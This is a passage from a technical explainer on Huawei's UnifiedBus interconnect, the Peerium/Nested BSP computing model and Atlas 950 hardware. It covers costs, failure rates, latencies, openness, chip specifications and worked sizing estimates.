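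In their paper, Liao and colleagues extend the pattern beyond the rack. They arrange 16 racks in a four-by-four grid and connect each rack directly to the others in its row and column, forming a group of 1,024 NPUs. Large switches connect up to eight of these groups.

The slides for the August 2025 Hot Chips talk show a simpler layout as a "real life example". The mesh ends at the rack, and a single tier of 128 large switches connects 128 racks. The Atlas 950 probably follows this layout, since it has the same number of NPUs per cabinet and the same maximum size. But the slides label the switches "100T", presumably 100 terabits per second, which would give each NPU about 0.2 terabytes per second each way. That is only half of what Xu's figure for UnifiedBus between racks probably implies, so the Atlas 950 may have more switches than the example.

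The savings that Huawei advertises are for the layout with direct links between racks. Liao and colleagues estimate that this version of UB-Mesh needs 98% fewer large switches and 93% fewer optical modules than a Clos network that gives every chip full bandwidth everywhere, and that the network's share of the system's cost falls from 67% to 20%. Based on Huawei's internal prices, the Clos system would cost 2.46 times as much to buy as UB-Mesh. A system with a mesh in each rack and switches between racks, as in the Hot Chips example, would cost 1.18 times as much as UB-Mesh. Most of the cost saving therefore comes from the mesh inside the rack, and the Atlas 950 can benefit from it too. But the Atlas 950 cannot save nearly as many optical modules, because all traffic between its racks goes through switches.

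The performance results in the paper come from a simulator that Liao and colleagues built and adjusted to match prototype hardware. They used it to estimate training speeds for up to 65,536 NPUs. Using a mesh instead of switches between racks slowed training of a 2-trillion-parameter model by 0.73%, or by 0.46% if traffic could also take detours and borrow capacity from the switches. With 64 times as many NPUs, each NPU still worked at more than 95% of its original speed. These results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than training a model on a machine of that size.

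### Surviving a failed link

A mesh has several routes between any two chips, so traffic can go around a broken link. In an ordinary network, nodes report a failure from one to the next. UB-Mesh calculates in advance which chips depend on each link, so the nodes at either end of a failed link can notify those chips directly. If an NPU fails, a spare one in the same rack takes its place. The other NPUs reach the spare through a switch, which adds a slight delay.

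For a system of 8,192 NPUs, Liao and colleagues estimate one network failure every 98.5 hours, compared with every 13.8 hours for a Clos network. Optical cables account for 574 of the Clos network's 633 expected failures per year. The 98.5-hour figure again assumes direct electrical links between neighbouring racks. The Hot Chips layout uses optical links for all connections between racks, so it would presumably fail more often unless the optics become more reliable.

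Processors wait for their loads to finish, so even a brief interruption can be a problem. According to the slides by Liao and colleagues, an optical link that drops out for more than 100 milliseconds can cause a processor to fail. They give a rate of 3.9 dropouts a day for a machine with 512 chips, but don't specify how long the dropouts last. At the same rate per chip, a machine with 8,192 chips would have 62 a day.

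Huawei's optical modules have backup lanes, and each connection is spread across two modules, so the data link layer can resend data by another path. Huawei's slides give a hundredfold increase in the time between failures, which would reduce the 62 dropouts to fewer than one a day. ServeTheHome's *Huawei Presents UB-Mesh Interconnect for Large AI SuperNodes at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) describes this increase as a target. It also reports that Huawei plans to keep whole racks in reserve. When a rack fails, the spare takes over, and the repaired rack becomes the new spare.

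### What the latency figures measure

Descriptions of UB contain latencies from 100 nanoseconds to several microseconds. Most of them are compatible, because they measure different things.

| Latency | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 150 ns | One hop, such as passing through a switch | Hot Chips slides by Liao and colleagues |
| 500 ns | A complete 64-byte load | *OpenURMA*, not Huawei's hardware |
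| Hundreds of ns | A load or store within a SuperPoD | 01.me |
| 2 µs | A round trip | Huawei's press release of September 2026 |
| 2 to 3 µs | A connection between cabinets | Xu |
| 2 to 5 µs | Reading or writing a large block | 01.me |

Figures of 100 and 200 nanoseconds are also quoted, often without explanation of what they include. They cannot be round trips across a large machine, because a signal takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel a metre of cable. Even without switches, a 100-nanosecond round trip is only possible between points at most 10 metres apart. Both figures would be reasonable for a single hop.

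The figure of 150 nanoseconds per hop is also consistent with a round trip of 2 microseconds. If a packet passes through three switches and 50 metres of cable each way, the switches take 900 nanoseconds and the cables take 500, which leaves 600 for the controllers and memory. A buyer who compared Huawei's time for one hop with a competitor's time for a round trip would overestimate UB's advantage more than tenfold.

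### One protocol or several?

Nvidia's NVLink also supports memory semantics, with loads and stores between chips, but only within a server or rack. Huawei wants programs to use the same operations throughout a SuperPoD.

A single protocol also lets designers reuse one controller on every type of chip. The NPU in the UB-Mesh paper has 72 UB lanes, which engineers can divide among CPUs, neighbouring NPUs and other racks. On a conventional accelerator, the PCIe and NVLink lanes have fixed uses.

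UB is a single specification, but it includes three address formats, three transport modes plus the option to skip transport, and several ways of handling congestion. These options exist because a memory load from the next board and a long transfer across a data centre need different treatment. Huawei has moved much of the complexity from the boundaries between protocols into the specification itself. This still spares programmers some work, but chip designers have to build and test more.

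UB packets can travel over ordinary Ethernet, but Li and colleagues write that the compact transport mode and the option to skip transport don't work there, so loads lose their fastest route. Where a switch translates between the two networks, UB also can't recommend exact speeds, because standard Ethernet packets have no room for the information. User group numbers shrink from 24 bits to 12, and administrators have to make sure no two groups end up with the same number.

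Nvidia's Western competitors use separate standards for the two kinds of network. UALink covers scale-up links between as many as 1,024 accelerators, while Ultra Ethernet improves the scale-out network between servers. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) date from July, so that standard is still developing too. A buyer can replace one network and keep the other, but software again has to deal with both.

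### How open is it?

Huawei calls the SuperPoD architecture "open-access". Anyone can download the UnifiedBus specification, and more than 30,000 business users in 26 countries have done so, according to Architects' Tech Alliance. Because the download is free, this number is a better measure of interest than of adoption.

Huawei published the software reference design under the Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt the document, even commercially, if they credit the source. But the licence explicitly excludes patents and trademarks, and UnifiedBus is a Huawei trademark. A company that wants to build compatible chips would need a separate assurance that Huawei won't sue it for patent infringement.

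Huawei also controls what goes into the specification. By contrast, the nonprofit UALink Consortium owns the *UALink 1.0 Specification* (2025), and its member companies develop the standard together. The UALink document is harder to get than Huawei's, since readers of the evaluation copy must first accept a legal agreement on behalf of their employer. But UALink gives companies more say in the next version, and for a manufacturer about to spend years designing a chip, that is probably worth more than easy access to the current one.

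Huawei has submitted its description of UB over Ethernet to the internet's standards community. The document is a proposal by three Huawei engineers and has no status as a standard. The body that assigns internet port numbers has reserved one for UB, but this only prevents conflicts with other protocols and isn't an endorsement.

OpenURMA is better evidence of openness, because it suggests that outsiders can build a working version from the published documents. Huawei has also released a network simulator and a tool for checking protocol designs, and gives researchers remote access to experimental hardware. It is unclear, however, whether any other company sells chips or switches that use the protocol. Architects' Tech Alliance names the Chinese chip makers Cambricon and Biren as companies that could benefit from UB, but mentions no compatible product from either. Until another company sells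 compatible hardware, SuperPoD customers will depend on Huawei for spare parts and expansions.

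## What is Peerium, and is the idea new?

Liao explains the theory behind Peerium in *Many Processors, Still One Computer*, where he calls the hardware side the Nested Parallel von Neumann Architecture. In 1945, the mathematician John von Neumann described a computer that keeps its program and data in one memory and executes instructions one after another. Liao asks how a million processors can work together as one such computer. He proposes hardware with nested layers, from the chip package through the board, rack and SuperPoD to the data hall, that match the nested rounds of the program.

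Huawei wrote in its announcement that Peerium "breaks through the Turing paradigm". Alan Turing showed in 1936 what computers can compute in principle, and Peerium doesn't change that. A million processors are faster than one, but a single processor with enough time and memory could solve the same problems. Liao doesn't claim otherwise and calls the design a continuation of von Neumann's idea. In its later English summary of the September press session, Huawei wrote "extends" instead of "breaks through".

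### Rounds of work, exchange and waiting

Liao builds on bulk synchronous parallel (BSP), a model of parallel computing that Leslie Valiant published in 1990. A BSP program runs in rounds. In each round, every processor computes with the data in its own memory, exchanges results with other processors, and waits at a barrier until all of them have finished. No processor uses the new data before the barrier, so programmers don't have to worry about the order in which messages arrive.

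The model also predicts how long a round takes. In the notation of *A Lower Bound Technique for Communication in BSP* (2017), the formula is:

time per round = w + h × g + l

Here w is the slowest processor's local work, h is the most data any processor sends or receives, g is the time per unit of data, and l is the time needed to synchronize all processors. Because w is a maximum, one slow processor delays the rest. If 999 processors finish their work in 70 microseconds and one takes 140, the others are idle for 70 microseconds.

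With these few numbers, designers can estimate how a program will perform on a machine before they write it. In *Thinking in Sync*, Bisseling and Yzelman point out that some algorithms are provably optimal for any g and l. They also note that the model ignores the unpredictable slowdowns that occur when processors overheat or correct errors, and that it has only one g and one l, as if all processors were equally far apart. In a real machine, two chips on the same board exchange data much faster than two chips in different halls, and a barrier across the whole machine makes every chip wait for the most distant one.

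### Rounds inside rounds

Nested BSP gives each level of the machine its own g and l. What counts as local work in an outer round is then a whole series of inner rounds, which a group of processors carries out among themselves:

time per outer round = inner rounds of the slowest group + data exchanged between groups × time per unit + waiting for all groups

Liao describes this only in words. Li and Hains (2012), in *SGL*, give a formula of this kind for a similar nested model.

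In an example with invented numbers, several SuperPoDs train one model together. In each training step, the chips inside each SuperPoD exchange data 1,000 times, and the SuperPoDs exchange data with each other once.

| Invented example | Inside a SuperPoD | Between SuperPoDs |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds per training step | 1,000 | 1 |
| Local work per round | 70 µs | the 1,000 inner rounds |
| Data per chip per round | 10 MB | 400 MB |
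| Time per megabyte | 2 µs | 20 µs |
| Waiting per round | 10 µs | 100 µs |

An inner round takes 70 + 10 × 2 + 10 = 100 microseconds, so 1,000 of them take 100 milliseconds. The outer exchange adds 8 milliseconds and the outer barrier adds 0.1, so the whole step takes 108.1 milliseconds. If engineers instead spread the tightly coupled groups over several SuperPoDs, the frequent exchanges would use the slow links. Each inner round would take 370 microseconds and the whole step 378.1 milliseconds, 3.5 times as long.

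In the nested version, doubling the speed of the links between SuperPoDs would save only 4 milliseconds, less than 4% of the step. Nested BSP is therefore a good reason to build large SuperPoDs, but it gives little reason to pay extra for fast links between them unless the outer exchanges are much larger or more frequent than in this example.

Nesting also reduces the time lost to brief delays. Suppose one chip in each of two SuperPoDs stalls for 5 milliseconds, at different moments. With a barrier across all SuperPoDs after every round, every chip would wait both times and the step would take 10 milliseconds longer. With nested barriers, each SuperPoD waits only for its own stalled chip, so the step takes only 5 milliseconds longer. A chip that is always slow still delays the whole machine, because the other SuperPoDs have to wait for it at the outer barrier. If it needs 140 microseconds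 of work in every inner round, the step takes 178.1 milliseconds.

The formula overestimates the running time of software that computes and communicates at the same time, as DeepSeek's does. Li and Hains acknowledge that their own model cannot express this overlap exactly.

### Which problems fit

Liao proposes that a problem suits a nested machine if engineers can divide it into smaller copies of itself, with little data exchanged between the pieces compared with the work done inside each one. Larger pieces should also be more self-sufficient, which happens when the work grows faster than the data exchanged.

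| Problem | Change in size | Work grows | Data exchanged grows | Liao's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | Tile sides double | 8 times | 4 times | Strong |
| 3D Fourier transform | Grid sides double, from 1,024 to 2,048 | 8.8 times | 8 times | Partial |
| Graph traversal | Number of connections doubles | about 2 times | about 2 times | Weak |

**Matrix multiplication**, which makes up most of the work in AI models, passes easily. Engineers cut the large tables of numbers into square tiles, and multiplying two tiles is itself a matrix multiplication. Multiplying tiles with 1,000 numbers on each side takes 2 billion operations and involves 3 million numbers (two input tiles and one output tile), or about 667 operations per number. Doubling the length of the sides raises this to about 1,333. A group of chips that takes on a larger tile therefore needs less communication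 for the same amount of work, whether the group fills a board or a SuperPoD.

**The 3D Fourier transform** breaks a three-dimensional grid of values, such as the pressures in a simulated gas, into waves. The chips transform the grid along one direction at a time, and between directions they have to move nearly every value to a different chip. The usual algorithm performs about 150 operations per value on a grid with 1,024 points on each side and 165 on one with 2,048, so giving each chip a larger piece of the grid hardly increases the computation per value moved. Liao recommends keeping the redistribution within a single hop of the network. A SuperPoD has plenty of memory for this. A full Atlas 950 with 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips has nearly 1,200 terabytes, and a grid with 32,768 points on each side takes up about 560 at 16 bytes per value.

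**Graph traversal** means following connections from one item to the next, for example from a person to their friends and on to the friends' friends. In many networks, a few members have a huge number of connections, and dividing the network always cuts a large share of them. The chips do little arithmetic and keep fetching small pieces of data from unpredictable places. Liao advises keeping such problems inside one SuperPoD. Spreading a graph over many machines is inefficient, but companies do it. Bisseling and Yzelman cite work at Facebook that used BSP-style rounds to process graphs with a trillion connections. Liao therefore goes too far when he writes that no amount of hierarchy in the hardware will make these problems scale.

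Liao stresses that how well a computation nests depends on the algorithm rather than the problem. Computing the gravity between every pair in a group of a million stars takes half a trillion separate calculations, which don't divide into self-contained pieces. A better algorithm treats a distant cluster of stars as a single body, and it nests very well.

Liao rates AI training and inference "very strong", which is too generous for one part of the work. The expert traffic in models such as DeepSeek-V3 resembles the redistribution step of the Fourier transform, so by his own test it should stay inside a SuperPoD. This is a minor restriction today, because even with one expert per chip, DeepSeek-V3's 256 experts would fill only a small part of an Atlas 950.

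### Nested rounds before Huawei

Valiant himself had already published a nested version of BSP, called Multi-BSP, in 2008. Bisseling and Yzelman describe a Multi-BSP computer as a group of smaller Multi-BSP computers or, at the lowest level, of ordinary processors, with different network speeds and memory sizes at each level. Liao defines Nested BSP in almost the same way, as a hierarchy in which every layer is a BSP machine with its own data rate and barrier synchronization time. Li and Hains mention an earlier version from 2005 with two levels, one for clusters and one for the grid that connects them.

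Liao cites Valiant's 1990 paper but not Multi-BSP, although people at Huawei knew about it. Yzelman was working for Huawei in France when he and Bisseling described Multi-BSP in 2016. Bill McColl, who helped develop BSP in the 1990s, runs a Huawei laboratory in Zurich. He and Liao have published a book together, *Mathematics for Future Computing and Communication*.

Liao also complains that programmers of large machines have to combine unrelated tools, one for communication between servers, one for the processor cores inside a server, and one for accelerators. Bisseling and Yzelman made the same complaint ten years earlier and proposed BSP as the remedy.

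Shared memory addresses are older still. *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (Ericson, 2026) describes two machines from the 1980s in which every processor could reach every memory module through a network. New York University built its Ultracomputer with 16 processors, and IBM's RP3 prototype had 64. Software on the RP3 could divide the memory into private and shared parts, much as a server with UnifiedBus shares only selected segments. Both projects used switches that merged simultaneous requests for the same address to prevent congestion. The extra circuits took up too much space on the chips of the time and slowed even ordinary reads. IBM then turned to machines whose processors had separate memories and exchanged messages.

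Researchers have also combined shared memory with BSP before. In *OS Support for Portable Bulk Synchronous Parallel Programs* (1994), Heddaya and Fahmy argued that shared-memory BSP could run efficiently on many kinds of parallel hardware.

### Equality and matching hardware

Liao extends Multi-BSP with the rule that all units at a level are peers, which gives Peerium its name. No unit needs permission from a central one to send data or join a barrier.

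The rule allows much faster transfers than Li and Hains's model, in which a master sends work to its subordinates and collects the results. Suppose 64 chips each have 10 megabytes to pass to another chip, at the 2 microseconds per megabyte of the earlier example. If everything goes through a master with a link of the same speed, the master takes 1.28 milliseconds to receive the data and another 1.28 milliseconds to send it out. If the chips send directly to each other, all the transfers finish in 0.02 milliseconds. Li and Hains saw the problem and suggested that software could convert such detours into direct transfers, but left this for later work.

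However, processors were already equal in Valiant's original BSP model, where any processor can send data to any other and none controls the rest. Liao's contribution is to require the same equality in the hardware at every level, and to include memory, drives and network cards. The CPUs in an Atlas 950 still assign the work, so Huawei overstates the change when it claims to overturn the "master–slave architecture", in which a CPU controls the other devices. The equality applies mainly to moving data, which Nvidia's processors can also do without the CPU.

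The other addition is a network built to match the nested program, with one protocol at every level. According to 母, Liao told journalists that passing data from the scale-up to the scale-out network takes about 150 nanoseconds with UnifiedBus, while switching from NVLink to InfiniBand takes at least a microsecond. The shorter delay helps with small, frequent exchanges between the two networks, but a well-nested program should have few of these, and a microsecond is negligible next to an outer exchange of 8 milliseconds.

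The hardware clearly goes beyond the shared-address machines of the 1980s in size. Liao writes that more than 8,000 units can complete a barrier in under 10 microseconds. This is plausible. A message takes about 1 microsecond if it needs half of Huawei's 2-microsecond round trip. If every chip notifies one other chip at a time, 8,192 chips need 13 rounds of messages, or about 13 microseconds, to know that all have finished. If each notifies three others at once, they need seven rounds, or about 7 microseconds.

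### An argument without an experiment

Liao argues for a design but reports no controlled experiment. He doesn't run the same program on the same chips with machine-wide barriers and then with nested ones, which would test Nested BSP. Nor does he compare direct transfers with transfers that a CPU starts, which would test the value of equality. He also doesn't explain how Huawei measured the 10-microsecond barrier. He rates 16 kinds of workload by his own judgment and sets no limit on how much overhead an exchange may add before a problem fails his test.

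His figure of about 100 nanoseconds for a communication round trip can hold only over a few metres. He also writes that time "folds" at each of six layers and that these gains multiply. If each layer divides the work between two units, six layers give 64 units, and the program can run at most 64 times as fast. A flat machine with 64 processors has the same limit. Nesting can help a machine get closer to that limit by reducing communication overhead, but it can't raise the limit.

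The best support for Nested BSP is that it mostly describes existing practice in AI training, where developers already nest their groups of chips this way by hand. Liao wants software to manage this structure directly, for example through PyPTO, Huawei's programming framework. He concedes that scientific programs written for flat machines would need reprogramming.

### A million processors as one computer

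Before the name Peerium appeared, Liao and colleagues gave the size of a SuperPoD as anything from 8 to a million chips in their August 2025 slides. But the largest SuperPoD in Huawei's plans that year, the Atlas 960, has 15,488. Verdict reported that the machine with more than a million NPUs would be a SuperCluster of several SuperPoDs. It would need at least 65 Atlas 960s. Live Science's *Computing architecture could make a million AI chips work as one* says only that this may happen "one day". The largest installation that Huawei says it is deploying has 256,000 cards.

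In the most modest sense, "one computer" means that all the processors work on one job. That claim is credible, and supercomputers have done something similar for years. Ericson lists IBM's Blue Gene/Q of 2012 with 1,572,864 processor cores, though each was far weaker than an Ascend chip. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, is a closer comparison. It has about 44,500 accelerators and can devote nearly all of them to a single simulation. With a million Ascend chips, developers could train about 122 copies of a model, each on 8,192 chips, and combine the corrections once per step.

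Huawei claims more than this when it promises "strong scaling to the million-processor level". Strong scaling means that a problem of fixed size runs faster as processors are added, which is harder than solving a bigger problem in the same time. In the invented example, an inner round takes 100 microseconds. With ten times as many chips, the work falls to 7 microseconds and the exchange, at best, to 2. The barrier still takes at least 10, so the round takes at least 19 microseconds and runs at most 5.3 times as fast. Unless the barrier gets faster, the speedup can't exceed tenfold, however many chips Huawei adds. Liao gives no measurements of strong scaling at any size.

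"One computer" can also mean that any processor can read any other's memory with an ordinary load instruction. UnifiedBus is designed for this, but reads still take longer over greater distances. A signal takes about 10 microseconds to travel through a kilometre of cable and back, and an Ascend 950 could perform 10 billion FP8 operations in that time. Programs that often wait for data from that far away would waste most of the machine's computing power.

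Nobody can build a computer this large in which distance doesn't affect link speed. Liao accepts this and only wants speed to fall gradually with distance instead of dropping suddenly at the edge of the rack, though Xu may want equal speeds everywhere. For problems that don't nest, Liao's rule is to fit each one inside a single SuperPoD. Someone searching a large graph would therefore have to treat a million-chip SuperCluster as at least 65 separate computers.

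A cluster that acts as a single computer also has to keep running when parts fail. At the failure rate that Liao and colleagues cite for 100,000 processors, a cluster of a million would have a failure about every three minutes. BSP helps a little because the end of a round is a natural time to save the program's state, as Bisseling and Yzelman note. Liao wants each layer to contain its own failures, but he doesn't explain how a training run would recover from a failure without making the other SuperPoDs wait.

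## What hardware is in the Atlas range?

The new Atlas machines all contain some version of the Ascend 950. The smallest product is a card with a single chip, and the largest is the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which Huawei announced with up to 8,192 chips. The speeds Huawei lists are theoretical maximums, and real programs run more slowly.

### Two chips with different memory

The 950PR and the 950DT calculate equally fast, but the 950DT reads its memory two and a half times as fast. According to Peddie in *Huawei's Ascend 950 AI processor*, the 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 1.6 terabytes per second.

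At 1 petaflops in FP8, the 950PR can perform 625 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, and the 950DT can perform 250. Each parameter takes up one byte, and in decode the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition per token. A 950DT therefore has to serve about 125 conversations at once before arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, limits its speed, and a 950PR has to serve more than 300. In prefill, a chip processing a 1,000-token prompt performs 2,000 operations for every byte it reads. Arithmetic then limits both chips, so the 950PR's cheaper memory is good enough.

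Huawei plans two successors for 2027, the 960DT and the 960PR. Their specifications in the table come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026), which follows a report in The Register.

| | 950PR | 950DT | 960DT | 960PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Prefill, recommendation | Decode, training | Decode, training | Prefill, recommendation |
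| Planned for | Early 2026 | End of 2026 | Early 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Speed in FP8 | 1 petaflops | 1 petaflops | 2 petaflops | 2 petaflops |
| Speed in FP4 | 2 petaflops | 2 petaflops | 4 petaflops | 8 petaflops |
| Memory | 128 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB | 192 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 9.6 TB/s | 2.4 TB/s |
| Link bandwidth | 2 TB/s | 2 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s |

The 960DT has twice the memory of the 950DT but can read all of it in 30 milliseconds, compared with 36 for the 950DT. Its links to other chips are only slightly faster. The FP4 figure for the 960PR is twice what Xu promised for the Ascend 960 in 2025. This could be a mistake, but ServerNews lists a similar ratio of FP4 to FP8 for the Ascend 970 and 980, so Huawei has probably changed the design.

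Some Ascend 950 chips are slower than the table suggests. Huawei's white paper on the chip lists the 950DT with 36, 32 or 28 cores. The 36-core version reaches 1,034 teraflops in FP8, just over 1 petaflops, and the others reach 919 and 804 teraflops, in proportion to their core counts. Manufacturers often switch off some cores so that they can sell chips with small defects. The 950DT also comes with either 144 or 96 gigabytes of memory.

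### The board and the cabinet

According to Huawei's product page, an Atlas 950 computing cabinet has 64 NPUs (950DT chips), 16 CPUs and 192 slots for ordinary memory. If the cabinet splits these parts evenly across eight boards, as a UB-Mesh rack does, each board has eight NPUs, two CPUs and 24 memory slots. Huawei's air-cooled Atlas 650E server has exactly these parts, so it is probably much the same board in its own case.

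The cabinet's 58.8 petaflops in FP8 come to 0.919 per chip, which matches the version with 32 cores. The chips also have the smaller memory, 96 gigabytes each, so the cabinet has 6.1 terabytes of HBM. The larger version would bring that to 9.2. The CPUs can have another 12.3 terabytes of ordinary, slower memory.

Each Ascend 950 has 18 ports, and each port carries 112 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. Each chip in the cabinet has 1.68 terabytes per second, which equals 15 of these ports. If, as Xu told journalists, up to 0.8 terabytes per second go to other racks, about half of the bandwidth stays inside the cabinet.

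A cabinet is 2.25 metres high, 60 centimetres wide and 1.4 metres deep, and weighs 1.7 tonnes. That is about 2 tonnes per square metre of floor, so a building designed for lighter equipment may need a stronger floor. The cabinet draws about 100 kilowatts, or 1.6 kilowatts per NPU, including its share of the CPUs, memory and cooling equipment. Liquid removes part of the heat and air removes the rest, so the building needs pipes as well as ventilation.

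### The full system of 8,192 NPUs

In his 2025 keynote, Xu said a full Atlas 950 has 128 computing cabinets and 32 communication cabinets and occupies 1,000 square metres. That is more than 6 square metres per cabinet, although a computing cabinet takes up less than one. The rest has to hold aisles and equipment. Liao defends this spacing, arguing that floor space is cheap compared with chips and that racks drawing a megawatt each are very hard to cool. Because optical cables cover long distances, Huawei can space the cabinets out and still run them as one machine.

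Huawei publishes the full system's floor space but not its total power draw, only that of one computing cabinet. At that rate, the 128 computing cabinets would draw about 12.8 megawatts and use 112 gigawatt-hours in a year of continuous operation. The communication cabinets and the building's cooling plant would add to this.

Most of the totals Xu announced follow from his per-chip figures. The last column of the table shows what 8,192 chips would provide if they matched those on the current product page.

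| | Per chip in Xu's keynote | Times 8,192 | Published total | With the chips on the product page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in FP8 | 1 petaflops | 8.2 exaflops | 8 exaflops | 7.5 exaflops |
| Speed in FP4 | 2 petaflops | 16.4 exaflops | 16 exaflops | 14.6 exaflops |
| HBM | 144 GB | 1,180 TB | 1,152 TB | 786 TB |
| Link bandwidth | 2 TB/s | 16.4 PB/s | 16.3 PB/s | 13.8 PB/s |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 32.8 PB/s | 6.7 PB/s (Liao) | 32.8 PB/s |

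An exaflops is 1,000 petaflops, and a petabyte (PB) is 1,000 terabytes. The small gap in the HBM row arises because Huawei divided by 1,024 instead of 1,000 to convert gigabytes into terabytes. But the difference between 1,152 and 786 terabytes is real, and a buyer who plans with Xu's total but receives chips with 96 gigabytes would have a third less memory than expected.

Liao gives 6.7 petabytes per second as the aggregate memory bandwidth of a machine with more than 8,000 nodes. This is inconsistent with the 950DT's memory bandwidth, because it would give each chip only 0.8 terabytes per second, a fifth of what the 950DT can read. He also gives 400 terabits (50 terabytes) per second for the "full interconnect", but Xu's total for the links is more than 300 times as high.

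Both numbers make sense if they describe traffic between cabinets. At 0.8 terabytes per second per chip, the 64 chips in a cabinet can exchange 410 terabits per second with other cabinets, and all 8,192 chips can exchange 6.6 petabytes per second. Liao probably gave the first figure for one cabinet and the second for the whole machine, and labelled them badly. Neither figure is the speed at which the chips read their own memory.

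### The version with 1,024 chips

Huawei planned to exhibit a machine with 16 computing cabinets and 1,024 chips at an AI industry conference in Jinan, in China's Shandong province, from 14 to 16 October 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026). The machine shown in Shanghai in July was the same size.

The article gives its speed as 2 exaflops in FP4. Sixteen cabinets with the specifications on the product page would reach 1.83 exaflops, so the figure is rounded up. They would draw about 1.6 megawatts. If Huawei keeps the full system's spacing and its ratio of four computing cabinets to one communication cabinet, the machine would have 20 cabinets and take up about 125 square metres.

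ChinaTechNews also mentions a "256-terabyte unified memory space". This is probably a limit on how much memory the processors can share, including the CPUs' ordinary memory, because 48-bit addresses can cover exactly 256 terabytes if a terabyte counts as 1,024 gigabytes. The HBM totals only 98 terabytes, at 96 gigabytes per chip.

The machine in Jinan may be the largest Atlas 950 that customers can currently order. Huawei's product page lists configurations of 64 and 1,024 NPUs, with 1,024 as the maximum. Xinhua's September report on the Ascend 960 also gave 1,024 as the previous generation's maximum. The 8,192-chip version was due in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026).

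For most buyers, the lack of intermediate sizes will matter more than the lack of the maximum size. With only two configurations instead of steps of 64 NPUs, a customer who outgrows one cabinet has to move to sixteen, which increases power from 100 kilowatts to 1.6 megawatts.

The lower maximum would affect developers who train very large models. In Liao's example with million-token texts, the groups for tensor and context parallelism together span 2,048 chips (16 × 128) and cause about 99% of the traffic. These groups would fit in a SuperPoD with 8,192 chips but not in one with 1,024, so some of the heaviest traffic would have to travel between SuperPoDs.

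### What a smaller organisation could buy

The smallest product is the Atlas 350, a card with one 950PR chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) gives the card's memory as up to 112 gigabytes and its speed as 1.56 petaflops in FP4, which matches the version with 28 cores. Huawei lists its power as under 600 watts. The card fits into a PCIe slot, so a company can add it to a server it already owns if the server has enough power and airflow.

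The card reads its memory at 1.4 terabytes per second, so reading all of it takes 80 milliseconds. A model that fills the card and uses all its parameters for every token can generate at most 12 or 13 tokens per second in a single conversation. This is fast enough for sorting documents or giving short answers, but slow for a programming assistant that writes long files.

The next step up is the air-cooled Atlas 850E. It scales from eight NPUs to 1,024, according to Techzine. Forrester gives the same maximum for the earlier Atlas 850, with up to 128 servers of eight NPUs each. A company could therefore start with one server and add more later, without the liquid cooling that the Atlas 950 needs.

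According to Huawei's data sheet, the Atlas 650E contains eight 950DT chips with 96 gigabytes each, 768 in total, and reaches 6.43 petaflops in FP8. That is 0.804 petaflops per chip, so these are the slowest versions, with 28 cores. The server takes up 14 rack units and draws up to 14.5 kilowatts. Three would fit into a standard rack, but together they would draw up to 43.5 kilowatts, more than many air-cooled server rooms can handle in one place.

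Air cooling is also somewhat less efficient. The 650E server needs up to 2.3 kilowatts per petaflops in FP8, compared with about 1.7 for the Atlas 950 cabinet. These figures are not quite comparable, because the server's is a maximum and the cabinet's is approximate.

Customers can join two of these servers, which doubles the total memory and gives each of the 16 chips a direct link to the other 15. In a single server, each chip uses seven ports to connect to its seven neighbours and has a link bandwidth of 784 gigabytes per second. In a joined pair, each chip uses 15 ports and its bandwidth rises to 1.68 terabytes per second.

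Larger groups can use ordinary Ethernet. Huawei's *Atlas 800 AI Server*, a web page that covers the 650E despite its title, lists 400 gigabits per second for each NPU in each direction. This equals 50 gigabytes per second, the same as in the network DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

George's all-in-one appliance would suit organisations that want to avoid most of the setup. But a buyer can't tell which models will run on it without knowing how many chips it contains and how much memory they have.

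### How many chips does a 300-gigabyte model need?

A model whose parameters take up 300 gigabytes has about 300 billion of them in FP8, or 600 billion in FP4. Dividing 300 by 96 gives just over 3, so four chips of the type in the Atlas 950 would hold the parameters. But the chips also need room for the KV cache of every conversation, and for the software and the results of the current calculation. The following formula gives a rough estimate:

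number of chips = (parameters + KV cache) / (0.9 × memory per chip), rounded up

The factor of 0.9 leaves a tenth of the memory for the software and current results. This share is an assumption, and the actual share depends on the software.

If 50 employees use the model at once, each with a conversation of 20,000 tokens, the KV cache has to hold a million tokens. Those tokens take up 70 gigabytes if the model compresses its cache as well as DeepSeek-V3 does, which brings the total to 370 gigabytes. If the model stores as much per token as Llama 3.1 405B, they take up 516 gigabytes, and the total is 816.

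| Memory per chip | Parameters alone | With a compact KV cache | With a large KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 GB (950DT) | 4 chips | 5 chips | 10 chips |
| 112 GB (950PR on the Atlas 350) | 3 chips | 4 chips | 9 chips |
| 144 GB (950DT) | 3 chips | 3 chips | 7 chips |

One server with eight 96-gigabyte chips is enough in the first case, but the second requires two. The organisation could also keep one server and allow fewer or shorter conversations. The eight chips have 691 gigabytes available after the deduction, which leaves 391 for the KV cache, or about 758,000 tokens with the larger cache. That is enough for 37 people to work at once with 20,000 tokens each.

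The Atlas 350 needs fewer chips than the smaller 950DT, but it reads data much more slowly. With the compact cache, four cards take 66 milliseconds to read 370 gigabytes, while a server with eight 950DT chips takes less than 12. That would limit each user to 15 tokens per second on the cards and 86 on the server, if the model uses all its parameters for every token.

Training the model takes far more memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, 300 billion parameters require 4.8 terabytes. After the same deduction of a tenth from each chip's 96 gigabytes, this takes 56 chips, so the model just fits into a single Atlas 950 cabinet. Most organisations adapt a model by training only a small set of added parameters, which takes much less memory.

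### Near-packaged optics

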